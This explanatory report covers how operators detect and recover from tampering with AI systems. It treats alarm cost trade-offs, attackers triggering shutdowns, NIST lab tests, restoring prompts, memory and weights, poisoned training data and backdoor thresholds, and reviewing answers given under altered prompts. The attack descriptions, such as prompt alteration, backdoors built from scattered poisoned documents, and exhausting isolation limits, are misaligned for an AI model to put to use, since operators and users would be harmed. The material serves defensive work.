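The document filter had 1,053 false alarms for each real one, so stopping makes sense only if *L* is more than 1,053 times *C*. If a second, independent filter confirms the alarm, *L* only has to be more than about 11 times *C*.

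The right response to an alarm also depends on what the system would stop. Suppose a poisoned document would do €5,000 of damage on average. With this filter, ignoring an alarm would lose about €4.75 on average. Holding back one sound document might cost €1 in lost usefulness, so the filter should hold back everything it flags. Taking the assistant offline for an hour might cost €20,000, so a single alarm from this filter could not justify it.

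A mismatch with a signed manifest is much stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how reliably the manifest is kept up to date. Suppose a company suffers one real attack on its prompts every two years, and its engineers forget to update the manifest once a month. That makes 24 false alarms for each real attack, so *L* has to be more than 24 times *C*. If the company's release software updates and signs the manifest automatically, and mistakes fall to one every two years, *L* only has to exceed *C*.

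*L* should include only the losses that stopping can still prevent. If a periodic check finds a prompt that changed yesterday, the answers the assistant has already given don't count. The operator can also pause the assistant for a few minutes before deciding whether to keep it stopped, while someone asks whether a colleague made the change. The short pause keeps *C* small, and the reply moves *p* close to 0 or 1.

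All three numbers are estimates, and *p* is the hardest to know for attacks that have never happened, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of a false stop, the system should stop whether the manifest produces 5 or 50 false alarms for each real attack.

### When the attacker wants the system to stop

An attacker can do harm by triggering a sound response to a failed check. GPUThor describes an attack that caused memory errors that made a graphics card stop about once an hour. Every alarm was real, and stopping kept corrupted data from spreading, but an attacker who wanted the card out of service would have succeeded.

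The same could happen to an assistant that shuts down whenever its prompt fails a hash check. If an intruder changed a single comma in the prompt, the alarm would be real, so *p* would be close to 1, but only the shutdown would do harm. For the rule to work here, *L* has to be the loss the shutdown prevents minus the loss it causes, which in this case is negative.

Setting off a statistical detector is easier still, because the attacker doesn't have to break in. If an assistant goes offline for ten minutes after each suspicious email, anyone can keep it offline all day by sending one every ten minutes. If it discards the flagged emails instead, it stays online.

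An operator can therefore match the response to the evidence. A graded plan might look like this:

| What happened | Automatic response | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags one document | Hold back the document | Reviews a sample of flagged documents |
| A detector flags many documents from one source | Hold back everything new from that source | Checks the source the same day |
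| A prompt fails its hash check | Load the signed copy and keep running | Investigates at once |
| The signed copy fails too | Block payments, deletions and other lasting actions | Decides whether to shut down |

An attacker who can forge a supplier's address could abuse even the second response by sending a batch of suspicious emails to get the real supplier blocked. The system should therefore verify the sender before blocking it.

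Limiting what automation may stop also helps. An operator with ten servers might let software isolate two of them and require a person's approval for more. This protects against accidents as well as attacks, since a faulty manifest sent to every server would otherwise cause the software to isolate all ten at once.

But an attacker can use up the limit, for example by making harmless changes on two servers and then attacking a third. The system should therefore alert someone immediately when it reaches the limit. The limit should also apply only to isolating servers, so that every server can still refuse any file that fails its hash check.

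A reduced service lowers the cost of acting on a false alarm. An assistant can answer from yesterday's documents, work without its memory, or hold payments until someone has reviewed the alarm. If this cuts *C* from €20,000 to €2,000, the expected loss needed to justify a response also falls to a tenth of what it was. The operator has to prepare and test the reduced mode in advance, and it must work without the suspect component. Such a mode may be essential in a factory or power plant, where an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous.

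### What the NIST laboratory tests showed

NIST built and tested an automatic response to corrupted data for its practice guide SP 1800-26, published in December 2020. NIST combined commercial products that compare files with a saved baseline, collect logs, quarantine machines and disable accounts. One of these products can automatically reverse changes to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. An AI assistant could restore a signed prompt in a similar way.

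The team simulated seven events:

| Event | What the system did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware from a website | Removed the program and quarantined the machines | Pass |
| Destructive program on a USB drive | Deleted copies of the program and kept it from running | Partial pass |
| Faulty script deletes a virtual machine | Recorded the deletion and helped identify the script | Pass |
| Email attachment that creates unauthorized accounts | Neutralized the attachment before it reached the inbox | Partial pass |
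| Insider deletes much of a database through a flawed web page | Recorded the changes and alerted staff | Pass |
| Insider alters files and their backups | Detected the changes, alerted staff and disabled the accounts | Pass |
| Hijacked server sends out a harmful update | Deleted the update and disconnected the machines | Partial pass |

The partial passes reflect fairly small gaps. For example, the software left the harmful program on the USB drive until someone tried to copy or run it.

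The database test most resembles the Lilli case. The system passed it fully, but passing only required it to record the changes, log who was using the web page and report the attack. It did not have to prevent or undo the deletion. If an intruder had rewritten Lilli's prompts, a system could have met the same standard while the assistant kept using the altered prompts until someone read the alert.

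NIST's tests don't show how often the system would interrupt legitimate work, because every scenario involved real damage or a real attack. The results include no response times, and the laboratory contained no AI models. NIST cautions that the testing was not comprehensive and did not involve skilled attackers. In the update scenario, detection largely relied on the assumption that someone had already reported the update as harmful.

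The McKinsey and Hugging Face incidents provide some containment times. McKinsey closed Lilli's unprotected endpoints the day after CodeWall's email, and Hugging Face took about two and a half days to remove the intruders. Neither company reported having to restore altered prompts or models, so the incidents don't show how long that would take.

An operator can test the response in a drill by altering a prompt in a copy of the system and timing how long the software takes to block it, switch to the trusted version and alert someone. Repeating the drill at three in the morning would show whether the response depends on who is on duty.

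### How to restore each kind of data

Restoration can take less than a second or several months, depending on what the attacker changed. The estimated times in this table assume a disk that reads 2 gigabytes a second, a 100-gigabyte model and a document store the size of Lilli's.

| Data | How to restore it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Load the last signed version | Under a second |
| One document | Load the last signed version and recompute its embedding | Seconds |
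| Search index | Recompute all 3.68 million embeddings at 1,000 a second | 1 hour |
| Agent memory | Remove the false note and everything derived from it | Minutes with good records, otherwise days |
| Model file or weights in memory | Reload a verified copy | 50 seconds |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning on clean data | Hours to days |
| Poisoned main training | Return to an earlier checkpoint or start again | Days to months |
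| Sensor readings | Mark the gap and use independent measurements | Depends on the equipment |
| Logs | Use the copies on a separate server | Minutes |

CoSAI likewise treats returning to an earlier model, purging poisoned memory and rebuilding the document index as separate choices, and its advice varies by the kind of AI system.

Replacing a prompt doesn't fix conversations that are under way. They still contain answers the model wrote under the altered instructions, and the model will read them again at its next turn. The operator should restart these conversations.

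Rolling back can also conflict with another defense. A well-designed checker rejects old manifests so that an attacker can't restore an older, flawed model, but it will also reject the operator's emergency rollback. The operator can solve this by making sure the old model has no known flaws, then signing it again under a new version number.

Altered weights in GPU memory are simple to fix if the file on disk is still correct, because the system can reload the model from it. Setting the damaged weights to zero, as RADAR does, can serve as a stopgap until the model has reloaded. If an attacker is still hammering the same GPU's memory, the reloaded weights may soon be wrong too, so the operator should move the model to another GPU.

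### Why an earlier checkpoint may not help

Returning to a checkpoint works well if the poisoned data arrived late in training. A fraud detector that retrains every hour can go back to the version from just before a bad batch, if it recorded when that batch arrived.

Rolling back to a clean checkpoint works badly if the poison is scattered throughout the training data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random over a 54-day training run, the model reads the first one, on average, after 1/251 of the run, or about five hours. A checkpoint from before then would save almost none of the work.

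A later checkpoint might still be usable. After 40% of the run, or about 22 days, the model would have read around 100 of the documents, too few to create a working backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But those experiments used one kind of backdoor and fairly small models, so relying on this figure would be risky. The developer would also have to find and remove the other 150 documents before continuing.

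Training the finished model further on clean data takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it may only weaken the backdoor. NSA and its partners note that outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean ones is possible only during training, so it can't repair a finished model.

The agencies also suggest combining several different models and using their consensus, so that poison in a few of them doesn't decide the result. This could also reduce the retraining needed after an attack. If a developer trains ten small models, each on a separate tenth of the data, and all the poison came from one supplier whose data went into a single tenth, only one model needs retraining. But if 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, all ten tenths would almost certainly contain some. The approach also suits small classifiers better than large language models, which would perform much worse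 if trained on only a tenth of the data.

Models built on a poisoned one may need repair too. The agencies warn that the bad data can compromise any of them, so the developer has to trace every fine-tuned version, including those that customers made.

### Backups that contain the same corruption

A backup can restore clean data only if it predates the corruption. NIST's *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (SP 1800-25), the companion guide, makes this point and tests several ways to protect backups. In one of its eight scenarios, an insider with stolen administrator credentials tries to alter both the files and their backups. The laboratory stored the backups on disks that prevent any change or deletion after writing, and passed the test.

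The laboratory also passed the other seven scenarios, but these mainly required the system to make backups and, in the insider scenario, to encrypt and protect them. The requirements did not include restoring a working system and timing the restoration. NIST covers recovery in a third guide, SP 1800-11.

Write-once storage protects a backup from later changes, but it also preserves any corruption already in the data. If a company keeps 30 daily backups and someone altered a prompt two months ago, every backup contains the altered prompt. Lilli's flaw was open for more than two years, so an operator in a case like that would need some much older backups.

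More backups take more space, and NIST mentions the trade-off between how often an organization makes them and how much write-once storage it can afford. At the earlier estimate of 7.4 gigabytes, a full daily copy of Lilli's document chunks would take up 2.7 terabytes a year, and an hourly copy 65 terabytes. Saving only the chunks that have changed would take far less space.

Restoring a backup discards more legitimate work when backups are infrequent. If an assistant saves one memory note for each of 500,000 monthly prompts, restoring a day-old backup would discard about 16,700 notes. With an append-only log of signed changes, the operator can recover most of them by restoring the backup and then replaying the changes made since, leaving out the intruder's.

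An investigator who can recognize the corruption can find the last sound backup by checking the middle one first. If it is corrupted, the change happened before that backup was made; otherwise, it happened afterward. Repeating this check on the remaining half finds the last sound copy among 365 daily backups in at most nine steps. The method assumes that the corruption stayed in place, because an intruder who temporarily restored the original data could mislead the search.

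### Reviewing what the system has already done

The first bad backup also helps date the start of the exposure window, which matters because restoring the data doesn't undo decisions the system has already made. Microsoft warns that an AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one. In the worst case calculated earlier, an assistant like Lilli would give about 16,700 answers between two daily checks.

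Software can do the first round of the review by asking each question again with the trusted prompt and comparing the new answer with the original. At ten seconds per answer, this takes 46 hours on one copy of the model, or 28 minutes on 100 copies. The log has to include the documents the model used the first time, because a legitimate policy change since then would also change the answer.

The two answers will rarely match word for word, so a second model has to compare their meaning. If it wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as different, people will have to read about 835 harmless answers, which takes about 28 hours at two minutes each. It may also miss a harmful answer that differs from the right one by only a single digit, in an account number for example.

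The reviewers should therefore begin with actions, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions, even if the software found nothing suspicious about them. A bank may be able to recall a payment from this morning but not one from last week, and a deleted file may still be in a backup that the system will soon overwrite. The reviewers should then check the answers that someone relied on in a decision about a patient, a loan or a job.

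Corrupted output can also come back as input. An agent may have saved a false answer in its memory, an employee may have pasted it into a report that is now in the document store, or a developer may have collected it as training data. Records of origin help investigators trace the copies, but a report assembled by hand probably has none. The operator therefore has to notify the people who used the assistant during the exposure window and ask what they did with its answers.
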